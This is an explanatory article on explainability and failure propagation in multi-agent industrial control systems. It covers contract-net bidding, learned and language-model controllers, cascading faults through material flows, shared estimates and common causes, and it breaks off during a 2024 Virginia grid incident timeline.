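# Explainability and failure propagation in autonomous multi-agent industrial control systems

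## Industrial control systems and the agents that coordinate them

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and software that run a physical process such as a chemical reactor, a power station or an assembly line. It is a form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). For most of their history, these systems have followed instructions that engineers wrote in advance, while people supervised them and made the larger decisions. Since the 1990s, manufacturers have also tried software agents, which are programs that observe part of a plant, choose actions towards a goal and exchange messages with other agents. Agents can divide work among machines or adjust a process without waiting for a person.

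Agents also create new ways for a mistake to spread through a plant, because the output of one agent is the input of the next. Failure propagation is the spread of a fault's effects from one machine, agent or plant to others. Explainability concerns whether the people in charge can find out why an agent made the decision that started the problem or passed it on.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly describe the structure of a control system with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

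| Level | Equipment | Established or possible AI uses, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory and distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
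| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow tools, including agents and language models; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

For example, a milling machine that cuts engine cylinder heads has a temperature sensor on its spindle and a valve in its coolant line, both at Level 0. At Level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensor and opens the valve when the spindle warms up. A PLC is a rugged computer that reads its inputs and sets its outputs in a fixed, repeated cycle. A supervisory system at Level 2 collects readings from this machine and its neighbours and displays them to an operator, along with any alarms. At Level 3, the manufacturing execution system assigns cylinder heads to machines, and a historian, a database of process measurements,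 records the spindle temperature over time. The order book and the purchasing department's software are at Levels 4 and 5.

Measurements travel up through these levels and instructions travel down. A changed customer order at the top can lead to a different cutting job at the bottom, and a bad temperature reading there can trigger a needless maintenance order higher up.

### From fixed hierarchy to cooperating agents

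In the classic arrangement, each level commands the one beneath it. A central scheduler draws up a plan and the machines carry it out, which works as long as the plan matches conditions in the plant. Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, trace the search for alternatives to the 1980s, when manufacturers introduced computer-integrated manufacturing to join automatic workstations into fully automated factories. In their view, this failed because the subsystems were hard to integrate into a larger whole. They responded by starting a research programme on design for the unexpected, so they were offering their own alternative to the approach they criticised.

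That alternative became known as holonic manufacturing. A holon is an autonomous, cooperating agent that is complete in itself and also part of something larger. The 1998 paper *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* sets out PROSA, an architecture developed at KU Leuven in Belgium. PROSA has three basic types of holon. A resource holon represents a piece of equipment; *A Novel Implementation Approach for Resource Holons* gives a robot, a conveyor and a machine as examples. A product holon holds the knowledge of how to make a type of part, and an order holon manages one job. In the example plant, the milling machine would have a resource holon, the recipe for cylinder heads would be in a product holon, and each cylinder head in production would have its own order holon.

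These designs keep some hierarchy. PROSA allows for staff holons, which give expert advice. ADACOR, another well-known architecture, includes supervisor holons that plan centrally when the aim is an optimal schedule. When something unexpected happens, ADACOR gives the individual holons more autonomy.

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that coordinate in a shared environment. In machine-to-machine coordination, machines or the agents that represent them agree on actions by exchanging messages, with no person in between. A cyber-physical production system networks its machines in this way and uses software that reacts to the physical process.

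The word "agent" has no settled definition. Cruz Salazar (2024) opens *Software Agents with Design Patterns for Industrial Automation Control*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, by asking whether an industrial agent is a kind of artificial intelligence or just a program. CISA defines AI agents as software that takes autonomous actions using AI and machine-learning models. An order holon that follows hand-written rules fits that definition poorly, yet it can send a cylinder head to the wrong machine just as a newer system can. A broader meaning that covers both kinds of system is more useful for studying how failures spread.

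### One negotiation, step by step

Agents without a common supervisor need a procedure for dividing up work. The best-known is the contract net, which Smith tested in a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). The idea soon reached factories. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild) describes a system at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler in which workpieces auction off their next task and machines bid for it.

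Suppose a cylinder head needs a row of holes and three machines are nearby. The example and its figures are invented, but the messages have the form that Smith specified. The cylinder head's agent is the manager because it has a task to assign, and the machine agent that gets the task becomes the contractor. The roles are temporary, and an agent can manage one contract while being the contractor in another.

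The manager begins by sending an announcement with four slots. The first, the eligibility specification, lists what a bidder must have, in this case a drilling spindle and a place in the same production cell. The second briefly describes the task. The third, the bid specification, lists the facts a bidder must send back, here the earliest start time and the state of the conveyor that carries finished parts away. The last is a deadline, say two seconds. The manager can send the announcement to every agent, to some of them or to just one.

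Each machine agent now checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others on offer. Machine 1 has no drilling spindle and does not answer. Machine 2 offers to start in 20 seconds but reports that its exit conveyor is almost full. Machine 3 offers to start in 50 seconds and reports a clear exit. In the original protocol, only idle agents may bid, and bids are binding. An agent with several open bids can therefore win several tasks at once, which it works through in order of arrival. Smith accepted this to save messages, but noted that an urgent task can wait behind a trivial one.

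The manager ranks the bids as they come in. It can award the contract at once if a bid is good enough, wait for the deadline and choose the best, or announce the task again if no suitable bid has arrived. Machine 2 would win if the manager compared only start times. A rule like Bussmann and Schild's, which counts both the work already at a machine and the flow of material out of it, can give the contract to Machine 3 instead. The award message contains the details the contractor needs to begin.

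Machine 3 drills the holes and sends a final report, with interim reports if the manager requests them. It may also subcontract part of the job, for example by announcing a transport task to the vehicles that fetch parts, which makes it the manager of that smaller contract. The original manager can send a termination message to cancel the contract and its subcontracts. If Machine 3 breaks down, the manager can detect this, announce the task again and award it to another machine. In their teaching slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) add a first stage called recognition, in which an agent establishes that it has a problem to hand out.

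The manager in this exchange had only two values in a message to go on for Machine 3. Smith specified the message slots but left their content to whoever applies the protocol, so a bid with a wrong value in the right slot looks like any other bid. Re-announcing the task helps when a contractor stops working, but not when it keeps working with incorrect information about its own conveyor.

In the factory version, a bottleneck can also spread upstream. When a machine's exit is blocked, the machine eventually stops accepting workpieces, and its input stream backs up. Bussmann and Schild designed this behavior deliberately, and it seems a sensible way to keep parts out of a jam. A sensor that wrongly reports a blocked exit would cause the same backup.

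### What different agents decide, and how far engineers can check them

A rule-based agent chooses among options that its programmers foresaw. In the drilling auction, for example, the agent compares two or three numbers using a fixed formula. Engineers can read the formula, list the combinations of inputs and test the difficult ones before connecting the agent to a machine. The same input always gives the same output. These checks provide less assurance about a group of agents than about a single agent, because messages from thirty agents can arrive in far too many different orders to test them all.

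A learned controller chooses settings, such as how far to open a valve or how much steam to feed a column, but its developers do not write the rule that connects measurements to those settings. In reinforcement learning, a common method, software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Once training stops, such a controller can be as repeatable as a hand-written rule, but it consists of a large set of learned parameters rather than a rule that engineers can read. Engineers therefore have to judge it by trials, which cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate. The automation company Yokogawa defines its "autonomous control AI", in Yokogawa (2025), as robust enough to handle, to a certain extent, situations that it has not met before. This appeals to buyers, but no list of tests can establish in advance how the controller will behave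 in those situations. Changes in the plant weaken the evidence from trials further, because a model can lose accuracy when production moves away from the conditions in its training data, an effect that CISA calls model drift.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, to choose its actions, and it can use software tools. It makes open-ended decisions, such as what a request means, which database to query, which tool to use next and when to stop. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), in *Agentic IoT*, a survey of agents for networked devices, describe the cycle as perceiving, reasoning, planning, acting and learning. Because some tool calls have physical effects, their design includes a module that checks every call against operating limits before it is carried out. The design is a proposal and does not describe a plant in service.

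Checking such an agent beforehand is hard because its inputs include free text, so nobody can list them all. CISA notes that developers also usually build in some randomness, so the outputs can vary. Passing a hundred tests is therefore evidence of how often the agent goes wrong on similar inputs, but gives little assurance that it will handle the next one correctly. Agents that cooperate in ordinary language may also use the same term for different things. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026) warns that language models cannot fully resolve differences in what data and documents mean across systems.

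A single plant can contain a language-model agent that suggests maintenance dates, a learned controller that adjusts the steam supply, and a PLC with fixed rules that holds the pressure limit. An independent safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The guarantees engineers can give about the whole plant depend heavily on which components may act without a person's approval.

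### Faults, failures and explanations

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, a program or a source of data. A failure occurs when a machine or system stops doing what it should. If the spindle sensor on the milling machine reads eight degrees too low, it has a fault, which may have no effect for weeks. On a hot day, though, the low reading causes the PLC to open the coolant valve too late. The spindle then expands and the machine cuts in the wrong place, which is a failure.

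The PLC ran its program correctly throughout, and inspecting its code would reveal no errors. It still made a faulty decision, meaning an action or message that is wrong for the true state of the process, whatever the cause. A programming error, a poorly trained model or an intruder could also cause a faulty decision.

An explanation is an account of a decision's causes that a person can understand and check. One example is "Machine 3 got the cylinder head because Machine 2 reported an almost full exit conveyor at 10:14", which a supervisor can check by looking up the message and going to see the conveyor. Explainability is the degree to which a system makes such accounts possible.

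CISA distinguishes explainability, which concerns the reasoning behind individual decisions, from transparency, which concerns how open the system's development and operation are as a whole. A system can have one without the other. A factory that owns the full source code of its auction has transparency, but it cannot tell from the code alone why a part went to Machine 3 on Tuesday, because that depended on Tuesday's bids. Conversely, a vendor might supply a reason with every valve movement but keep the model and its training data secret, which would leave the operator little means of checking whether the stated reasons are true.

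### What plants use in late 2026

In the available accounts, language-model agents mostly serve as advisers at Level 3 and above. The AI agents that directly control some physical processes are learned controllers, and the evidence about them comes from their vendor.

The older, rule-based agents did reach production. The publisher's biography of Bussmann says he brought into operation "the probably first full-scale industrial agent-based manufacturing control system". *ProVis.Agent*, by Jacke, Sauer and Sutschet, describes an agent-based monitoring and control system at DaimlerChrysler's car plant in Bremen. It was part of the manufacturing execution system, which places it at Level 3. Much of its output was advice. According to Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production*, it worked out what the control-room worker had to do to reach the production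 target, such as postponing a break, moving workers along the line or changing the order of the vehicles. These accounts all rely on claims by the developers or, in Bussmann's case, his publisher.

Multi-agent industrial control systems did not spread widely, and simpler software was sufficient. Fraunhofer IOSB attributes the limited adoption to immature networks and business software, AI that was brittle and slow, and agents that were not intelligent enough to justify their complexity.

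The clearest case of direct control today is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents run the plant's acid gas removal, which uses chemicals called amines and a good deal of steam. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing production control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. The agents work at about Level 2 of the Purdue model, with effects down to the valves.

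The announcement claims 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, about 5 per cent less power, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are initial results from a press release that gives no baseline or measuring period, and the company said its detailed evaluation was still under way. An Aramco vice-president praises the project in the same release but adds no measurements. The claim that the agents run the unit is more credible than the percentages, because a named customer publicly supports it. In one earlier case, the same vendor, Yokogawa, announced in March 2023 that an ENEOS Materials chemical plant had officially adopted its control AI after a year of stable operation.

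Krans and Idzikowski (2026), engineers at a firm that builds industrial control systems, report in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial deployments of language-model agents are still in the earliest phase, in which agents watch data, flag anomalies and leave the decision to a person. For example, an agent might notice that a machine's failures follow the number of operating cycles rather than the calendar, and recommend a new maintenance schedule. The two engineers consider agents that rewrite control logic in real time a long-term prospect. They base these judgements on their experience as practitioners and give no count of plants, but their employer would presumably gain from wider adoption, which makes their caution somewhat more credible.

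In a guest article for Fraunhofer IOSB, the software company EDI describes an agent that drafts shift plans for supervisors and another that turns the logs of grinding machines into service tickets. EDI calls its applications successful but gives no figures. The same issue presents a decision-support agent for power grid control rooms. CISA also places language models typically in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the OT network.

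There is little independent research on adoption. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies and placed the companies' production use at Levels 1 to 3 of a six-level maturity scale (unrelated to the Purdue levels). Four companies had gone further in experiments. The obstacles included outputs that vary from run to run and having no way to qualify an agent for production. The interviews were about software development, so they are only indirect evidence about plant control. If companies hesitate to use agents on code, which they can test and roll back, they have more reason to hesitate to use them on a reactor. The trade publisher TechTarget also concludes that industrial agents coordinate work more than they control equipment, but it relies on a 2026 interview study with a very similar list of obstacles,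 probably the same one, and should not count as separate confirmation.

None of these sources reports a language-model agent directly controlling a working industrial process, but they may miss some use. Krans and Idzikowski observe that engineers and operators already experiment with AI tools on their own initiative, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems. A survey of official deployments would not include these experiments.

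## How a faulty decision passes between machines and plants

An agent can cause trouble elsewhere without directly controlling any equipment. If an advisory program recommends the wrong maintenance date and a supervisor accepts it, a machine stops on a busy day. The machines after it run short of parts, and a customer's plant may get a late delivery. The supervisor and everyone after may have acted sensibly on the information they had.

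*CASCADE* (Bi, 2026), a simulation study of agents that repair disrupted production plans, models an industrial system as two connected networks. One consists of physical dependencies, such as the supply of castings from a foundry to a machine shop, and the other of the communication links between agents. A faulty decision can travel through these networks as a shortage or surplus, as a promise that other agents rely on, or as a wrong estimate that they adopt. Several units can also fail together without passing anything to one another, because they share a component, model, setting or data source. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrative and do not come from real plants.

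### Material and energy flows

In a hypothetical ring of three plants, a foundry casts cylinder heads, a machining plant cuts them and collects the aluminium chips, and a remelting plant turns the chips back into metal for the foundry. An agent at the foundry sets a furnace too low, and output falls 10 per cent below plan. The fault starts as a wrong number in the foundry's control system and reaches the machining plant as a shortage of castings.

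How far the shortage travels depends on how strongly each plant reacts to its supplier. The simplest description is a linear model:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

Here x(t) lists the plants' deviations from plan at step t, and A is a square matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the deviation that appears at plant i one step after a one-unit deviation at plant j. Each plant in the ring affects only the next one. If all three plants pass on the same fraction g of their deviation, the rows of A are (0, 0, g), (g, 0, 0) and (0, g, 0).

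A multiplies certain patterns of deviation by a number, called an eigenvalue, without changing their shape. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. If it is below 1, repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks every deviation towards zero. If it is above 1, at least one pattern grows at every step, and so does any deviation that contains that pattern. In the ring, three steps bring a deviation back to its starting point, multiplied by g³. Every eigenvalue λ therefore satisfies λ³ = g³, and the spectral radius is g.

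| Steps | Deviation if each plant passes on 0.8 | Deviation if each plant passes on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 23.6 |

A factor of 0.8 could describe a plant whose stock of parts covers a fifth of any shortage. A factor of 1.1 could describe a plant whose scheduling agent responds to a 10 per cent shortage by cutting deliveries by 11 per cent to rebuild the plant's reserve. This policy may be reasonable for one plant but is harmful when all three follow it.

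The factors can differ between plants. With factors of 0.5, 1.6 and 1.2, one lap of the loop multiplies a deviation by 0.96, so it slowly dies out even though two of the plants amplify it. If an engineer makes the third plant slightly more sensitive, raising its factor to 1.3, the product becomes 1.04 and deviations grow. Data from that plant alone would not show that the loop had become unstable, because stability depends on the product of all three factors.

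A lasting fault adds a new deviation at every step. Suppose each plant loses 1 per cent of its planned output per step. If the existing deviation is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 per cent, but if it is multiplied by 1.1, the total keeps growing. *Modeling and stability analysis of autonomously controlled production networks* (Kosmykov, 2011) defines stability in roughly this sense, with inventories and unfinished work staying within bounds as long as outside disturbances do. Its models also include transport times. Delays matter because an agent may repeat a correction before the effect of the first one can be measured.

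The spectral radius describes only how a deviation behaves in the long run. In a chain of four plants without a loop, where each plant passes on 1.5 times the deviation it receives, a deviation of 10 units at the first plant grows to 15, then 22.5, then 33.75 units at the last. The spectral radius is zero despite this growth, because the deviation leaves the chain after the last plant.

Orders in a supply chain become more variable in this way from the customer back to the factory, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures the effect as the ratio of demand variability between two neighbouring stages. A ratio above 1 means amplification, and a ratio below 1 means smoothing. The usual experiment is the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory place orders with delayed feedback.

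Software agents also amplify swings in orders. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical language-model agents reproduced this bullwhip effect in a simulated supply chain, and the effect was clear in a statistical test on 96 observations. The agents' orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies. Sharing information between stages reduced the variance in all four agent configurations. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that such agents can decide differently from run to run even when demand and stock levels are the same. These simulations concern orders rather than machine settings, but a factory's orders become its production schedule.

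A deviation can also spread between neighbouring plants through a shared energy supply. If one plant draws too much steam from a shared main, the pressure falls for the others. Their controllers open the valves wider to compensate, which lowers the pressure further.

Linear models have worked reasonably well as design tools. *Dynamic modeling of production networks of autonomous work systems* (Duffie, Roy and Shi, 2008) used control theory to predict how unfinished work and lead times respond when each work system adjusts its own capacity, and illustrated the method with industrial data. *Dynamics of WIP Regulation in Large Production Networks of Autonomous Work Systems* (Duffie and Shi, 2010) compared work systems that share information about expected orders with ones that do not.

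The linear approximation is good only for small deviations. A buffer of forty castings absorbs a shortage of thirty, but a shortage of sixty empties it and stops the next machine, so no single factor describes both cases. The linear model also cannot predict how far a deviation will grow before the plant runs out of material or trips a safety limit. *Modelling and Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamics in Autonomous Heterarchical Manufacturing Systems Control* covers factories in which parts choose their own arrival times, and it treats these factories as highly non-linear from the outset. In such a factory, a spectral radius below 1 is only weak evidence that large disturbances will die out.

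### Negotiated commitments

In the contract-net protocol, machines bid for work that another agent announces, so a wrong estimate in one bid can send the work to the wrong machine before any material moves. Suppose a milling machine has a worn tool and needs 12 minutes per cylinder head, but its agent still bids 6 minutes, the time measured with a new tool. A second machine correctly bids 9 minutes. The first machine wins a lot of ten parts, promises to finish in 60 minutes and takes 120.

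The manager's agent books a truck based on the promise, and the truck company's agent passes the arrival time to an engine plant 45 minutes away. Trucks leave every two hours.

| Event | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Machining starts | 08:00 | 08:00 |
| Ten cylinder heads finished | 09:00 | 10:00 |
| Truck leaves | 09:15 | 11:15 |
| Lot reaches the engine plant | 10:00 | 12:00 |

A one-hour error at the machine has grown to two hours at the engine plant. The agent there had reserved an assembly line for 10:30 and may have promised finished engines to someone else on that basis. The line now stands idle or takes another job, in which case the cylinder heads must wait for a new slot after they arrive.

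The second machine would have finished at 09:30 and missed the same truck, so it would not have delivered the lot any earlier. But with a correct bid, the engine plant would have known from the start to expect the lot at noon and could have used the line for something else. All the harm in this example comes from the plans that other agents built on the false bid.

Slack in the schedule limits the damage. If the truck had been due to leave at 10:15, the lot would have been on it and the engine plant would not have been affected. Early checks also help. The first part takes 12 minutes instead of 6, so an interim report at 08:12 would expose the error in time for the manager to warn the engine plant.

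Auctions also make this kind of error more common because the award rule favours optimistic bids. Suppose two machines both need 12 minutes per part, and each independently bids either 9 or 15 with equal probability. Each machine's bids are correct on average, but the lower of the two bids is 9 in three cases out of four. The manager therefore receives winning bids that average 10.5 minutes, which is 1.5 minutes too short.

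Commitments can spread upstream too. In Bi's scheme, an agent with an unmet need sends requests to a few suitable agents nearby, collects offers and assembles a tentative plan. It then checks that the plan meets the need and stays within limits on risk and on changes to the original schedule. The agent confirms the contracts if the plan passes both checks and widens its search if it doesn't. If a supplier that wins a contract needs extra material or transport, it sends out its own requests. One broken machine can thus lead to a series of new contracts among suppliers that never dealt with it.

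Bi tested the scheme in a simulated factory with 20 machines, 6 mobile robots and 100 products. Machines broke down at random, destroying any product on them. One version of the agents estimated whether a new assignment would delay other products or overload the chosen machine, and weighted the danger of a breakdown four times as heavily as a delay. The average number of damaged products fell from 7.0 to 3.8, and the number of broken machines from 7.84 to 4.52. With only five trials, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the direction is plausible.

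A second simulation covered a supply chain for car cockpits in which one supplier's lead time increased. When the lead time doubled, cautious agents reduced a measure of lateness from 8 to 3 and raised costs by about 1.4 per cent. When it rose by only 20 per cent, caution made no difference to lateness. Paying more for commitments that are likely to hold therefore seems worthwhile mainly when disruptions are large.

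Bi also concludes that disruptions spread further where suppliers depend closely on one another and have few substitutes. This is plausible, but little data supports it. Only two scenarios combined high connectivity with low redundancy, and the reported group sizes add up to 84 scenarios, although the comparison is supposed to cover 73. No test included an agent that bid with wrong data about itself.

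### Shared estimates

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes coordination failures, such as an erroneous handoff, from failures in which an error or wrong belief spreads between agents. The false bid begins as a coordination failure and becomes the second kind once other agents plan around it. Agents also often combine their measurements into a shared estimate, because an average is usually more accurate than a single reading. If that estimate is wrong, the agents are exchanging a wrong belief from the start.

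Four plants share a steam network, and each has an agent that estimates the total demand for the next hour. Three agents start with estimates of 98, 100 and 102 tonnes. The fourth has a frozen meter and always reports 160. In every round, each working agent replaces its estimate with the average of all four, while the fourth ignores what it receives.

After the first round, the three agents are all at (98 + 100 + 102 + 160)/4 = 115. After the second they are at (3 × 115 + 160)/4 = 126.25, and after the third at about 134.7. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining gap to 160, so the gap after k rounds is 60 × (3/4)ᵏ. After ten rounds the agents are at about 156.6, and a boiler that follows their estimate produces over 50% more steam than the plants need.

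A single bad reading would do much less harm. If the fourth agent started at 160 but then joined in the averaging, all four would settle at 115. The frozen agent has more influence because its value never changes, so the others keep moving towards it. The three correct measurements offer no protection because the procedure uses them only once, at the start.

The error also becomes harder to notice as it spreads. At first, one value is far from the other three, which nearly match, and an operator would probably suspect the outlier. Ten rounds later, all four are within 4 tonnes of each other. An alarm that sounds when agents disagree would stop sounding just as the estimate became most wrong, and the operator might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

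How far the agents drift depends on the averaging rule. If each of the three takes a fresh measurement of 100 in every round and averages it equally with the group average, they settle at 112 instead of 160. They stay at 112 for as long as the meter is frozen, but the fresh measurements prevent them from drifting further. A filter that discards extreme values, one of the engineering safeguards discussed later, can remove more of the error. The example also assumes that every agent hears from every other. In a sparser network the wrong value spreads more slowly, which gives people more time to find the faulty meter.

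### Common causes

Two units can fail within minutes of each other without either affecting the other. Engineers often install a second unit in case the first fails, and how much this helps depends on whether the two fail independently.

Let each of two redundant controllers have a probability of 0.01 of failing when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. It assigns a fraction β of each unit's failure probability Q to causes that disable both units at once, and treats the remainder as independent. The probability that both fail is then approximately

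βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives a joint failure probability of 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081. That is nearly eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by assuming the failures are independent, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it.

In this example, making the units more different from each other lowers the probability that all fail more than adding another copy does. A third identical unit lowers it only to about 0.00100, because the shared cause disables that unit along with the others. Keeping two units but making them different enough to halve β lowers the probability to about 0.00059.

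Learned controllers can share causes of failure that are hard to see from the plant floor. Suppose a vendor trains one controller and installs it on two boilers, but the training simulator never included very cold feedwater. On the first freezing morning, both controllers receive inputs unlike any in their training, and each may open its boiler's valve too far. The boilers have separate processors and power supplies, so the second controller protects against a hardware fault. It offers almost no protection against a gap in the training, because identical software gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so β is close to 1 for this kind of failure.

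A software update can suddenly expose two boilers to the same failure. Boilers that run different versions are unlikely to share every defect, but when the vendor installs the same new version on both, any new defect can appear on both at once. Updating one boiler a week before the other gives a new defect time to appear while the second boiler still runs the older version, although a mild week would not reveal a defect that appears only in freezing weather.

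Language-model agents from different suppliers may also use the same underlying model. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) warns that factories built around such agents may come to depend on the model's provider for thinking that their own engineers used to do. An outage or a change at the provider could then affect both a scheduling agent and the agent that checks its schedules. Because these models' outputs vary randomly, two agents will not always make the same mistake, but their mistakes are still far from independent. The warning is an argument about how the industry might develop, and the paper gives no failure rate.

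The main weakness of the beta-factor model is that β is hard to estimate. Engineers base it on failure records and on judgements about how similar the units are, but few learned controllers have been in service long enough to have such records. A value of 0.1 may suit two pumps from one manufacturer but be far too low for two copies of one neural network. The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, though in practice it might affect only two out of three.

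Common-cause failures are especially hard for investigators to trace. A delay or a wrong estimate that passes from one unit to the next leaves a trail of messages or missing parts. The message logs of the two boilers will show no such trail after a common-cause failure, because the connection lies in the vendor's training data or in the date of an update.

### Instability in simulated factories

Agents can also disturb a factory by reacting too readily to one another. *A Nervousness Regulator Framework for Dynamic Hybrid Control Architectures* (Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues, 2016) uses the term nervousness for erratic changes in a system's decisions or intentions that leave the system too little time to settle. Its example is a product that keeps switching its choice of machine. Delayed information makes this worse. If ten orders receive a report that a machine is idle and all of them choose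 it, a long queue soon forms. When the delayed report of the queue reaches them, they may all switch to another machine and create a queue there.

Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues (2013) write in *Structural Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* that agents which reorganise themselves tend to make a system unstable, and that a small change in one part can have a huge effect elsewhere or later. Their design passes every proposed change through a stabiliser, which can refuse it if changes are coming too fast or if other agents are changing at the same time. In *Nervousness in dynamic self-organized holonic multi-agent systems*, Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues (2012) had already based such a stabiliser on a standard feedback controller, which responds to the present deviation, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and tested it on a simulated manufacturing system.

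The experiment in the 2013 work tested the effect of letting simulated machines move to new positions when a large order arrived. With this ability switched on, the time to finish all the orders fell from 1,147.5 to 1,112 seconds, and the share of time spent on transport fell from 19.4 to 14.9 per cent. This supports reorganisation under changing demand. The comparison did not switch the stabiliser off, so it gives no estimate of how often the system would have become unstable without it.

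Jimenez and colleagues compared a system with and without a regulator. They emulated a real cell of seven workstations at the University of Valenciennes in France. Seven jobs could each follow one of two decision rules, which gave 128 possible operating modes. Every 20 time units, the control system evaluated whether to switch to another mode. The regulator randomly blocked each switch with a probability of 10%.

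| Control of the emulated cell | Time to finish all jobs (time units) |
|---|---|
| Fixed operating mode | 607 |
| Switching without a regulator | 509.40 |
| Switching with a regulator | 473.76 |

Frequent switching beat the fixed mode by about 16 per cent, and blocking some of the switches saved another 7 per cent. The comparison of the two switching versions used 30 runs of each and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). This is modest evidence that limiting the switching helps, but Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not demonstrate that constant switching causes nervousness.

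Another experiment by Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues gives some reason to prefer local decisions. *Behavioural validation of the ADACOR2 Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing System* (2015) compares four simulated ways of controlling the Valenciennes cell: a strict hierarchy, fully independent agents, and two versions of the partly hierarchical ADACOR architecture. Each ran 30 times in each of five production scenarios. Without disturbances, the independent agents were slowest because each considered only its next step. When one machine repeatedly broke down for 60 seconds, the independent agents lost the least time relative to their undisturbed runs, and the hierarchy lost the most. The newer ADACOR version finished soonest under disturbance.

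A failure can spread further under central control if the rest of the plant has to wait for a new plan. This general conclusion is less secure than one might expect from the number of studies, because the experiments by Jimenez's group and the 2013 and 2015 experiments by Barbosa's group all used the Valenciennes cell or an adaptation of it, and Leitão and Trentesaux took part in all three.

Bartels, Komesker and colleagues, a separate team with members at Volkswagen and a German AI research centre, studied a larger factory layout in which vehicles carry products between freely chosen stations. In *Dependable Cyber-Physical Matrix Production Systems utilizing Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*, they warn that such loosely coupled systems can become unstable. They simulated a day's plan for 200 products under three strategies, on machines that were available 95 per cent of the time. One strategy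 followed the central schedule strictly. In the other two, learned agents at each station could reassign work, and their decisions took either higher or lower priority than the schedule.

| Strategy | Total time (s) | Average delay per order (s) | Vehicle use (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central schedule | 13,710 | 1,524 | 419,325 |
| Learned agents, high priority | 12,877 | 916.3 | 612,134 |
| Learned agents, low priority | 13,757 | 906.9 | 666,099 |

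The high-priority agents finished about 6 per cent sooner than the central schedule. The low-priority agents had the smallest average delay but took slightly longer in total than the central schedule, so decisions that helped individual orders did not shorten the total time. Both groups also relied more on the vehicles, whose use rose by 46 and 59 per cent. In a plant with fewer vehicles, that extra traffic could become the next bottleneck. Bartels and colleagues report one total time per strategy and no spread between runs, so the 47-second difference between the slowest two strategies may be due to chance.

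The disturbances in these factory simulations were mostly broken machines and large orders, and the agents received correct information about them. None of the simulations included the harder test of an agent that reports a false processing time or a frozen measurement as correct. Real outages provide better evidence about failures that began with wrong settings or wrong data.

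## Incidents in which automatic controllers failed together

In separate incidents at data centres in Virginia, power stations in Spain and Toyota's assembly plants in Japan, many automatic systems stopped or disconnected at almost the same time. These incidents occurred in working installations, so they show effects that the factory simulations left out. All three involved conventional automation, such as protective relays, generators with fixed settings and servers that process orders, and the official accounts do not attribute any of them to a learned controller or a language-model agent.

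### Data centres in Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a permanent fault. Within 90 seconds, nearby data centres had moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid to their own backup power. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the event without naming the state. It was published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the utility Dominion's zone, and Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* names Northern Virginia.

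Many faults on power lines are brief, so an automatic control reconnects the line after a short wait. On this line, the control made three attempts from each end. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

| Cause of the dip | Time | Seconds since the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrester fails | 19:00:23.351 | 0 | 42 |
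| First reconnection, both ends at once | 19:00:23.883 | 0.5 | 66 |
| Second reconnection, end A | 19:00:39.211 | 15.9 | 58 |
| Second reconnection, end B | 19:00:44.630 | 21.3 | 50 |
| Third reconnection, end A | 19:01:39.600 | 76.2 | 66 |
| Third reconnection, end B | 19:01:45.016 | 81.7 | 59 |

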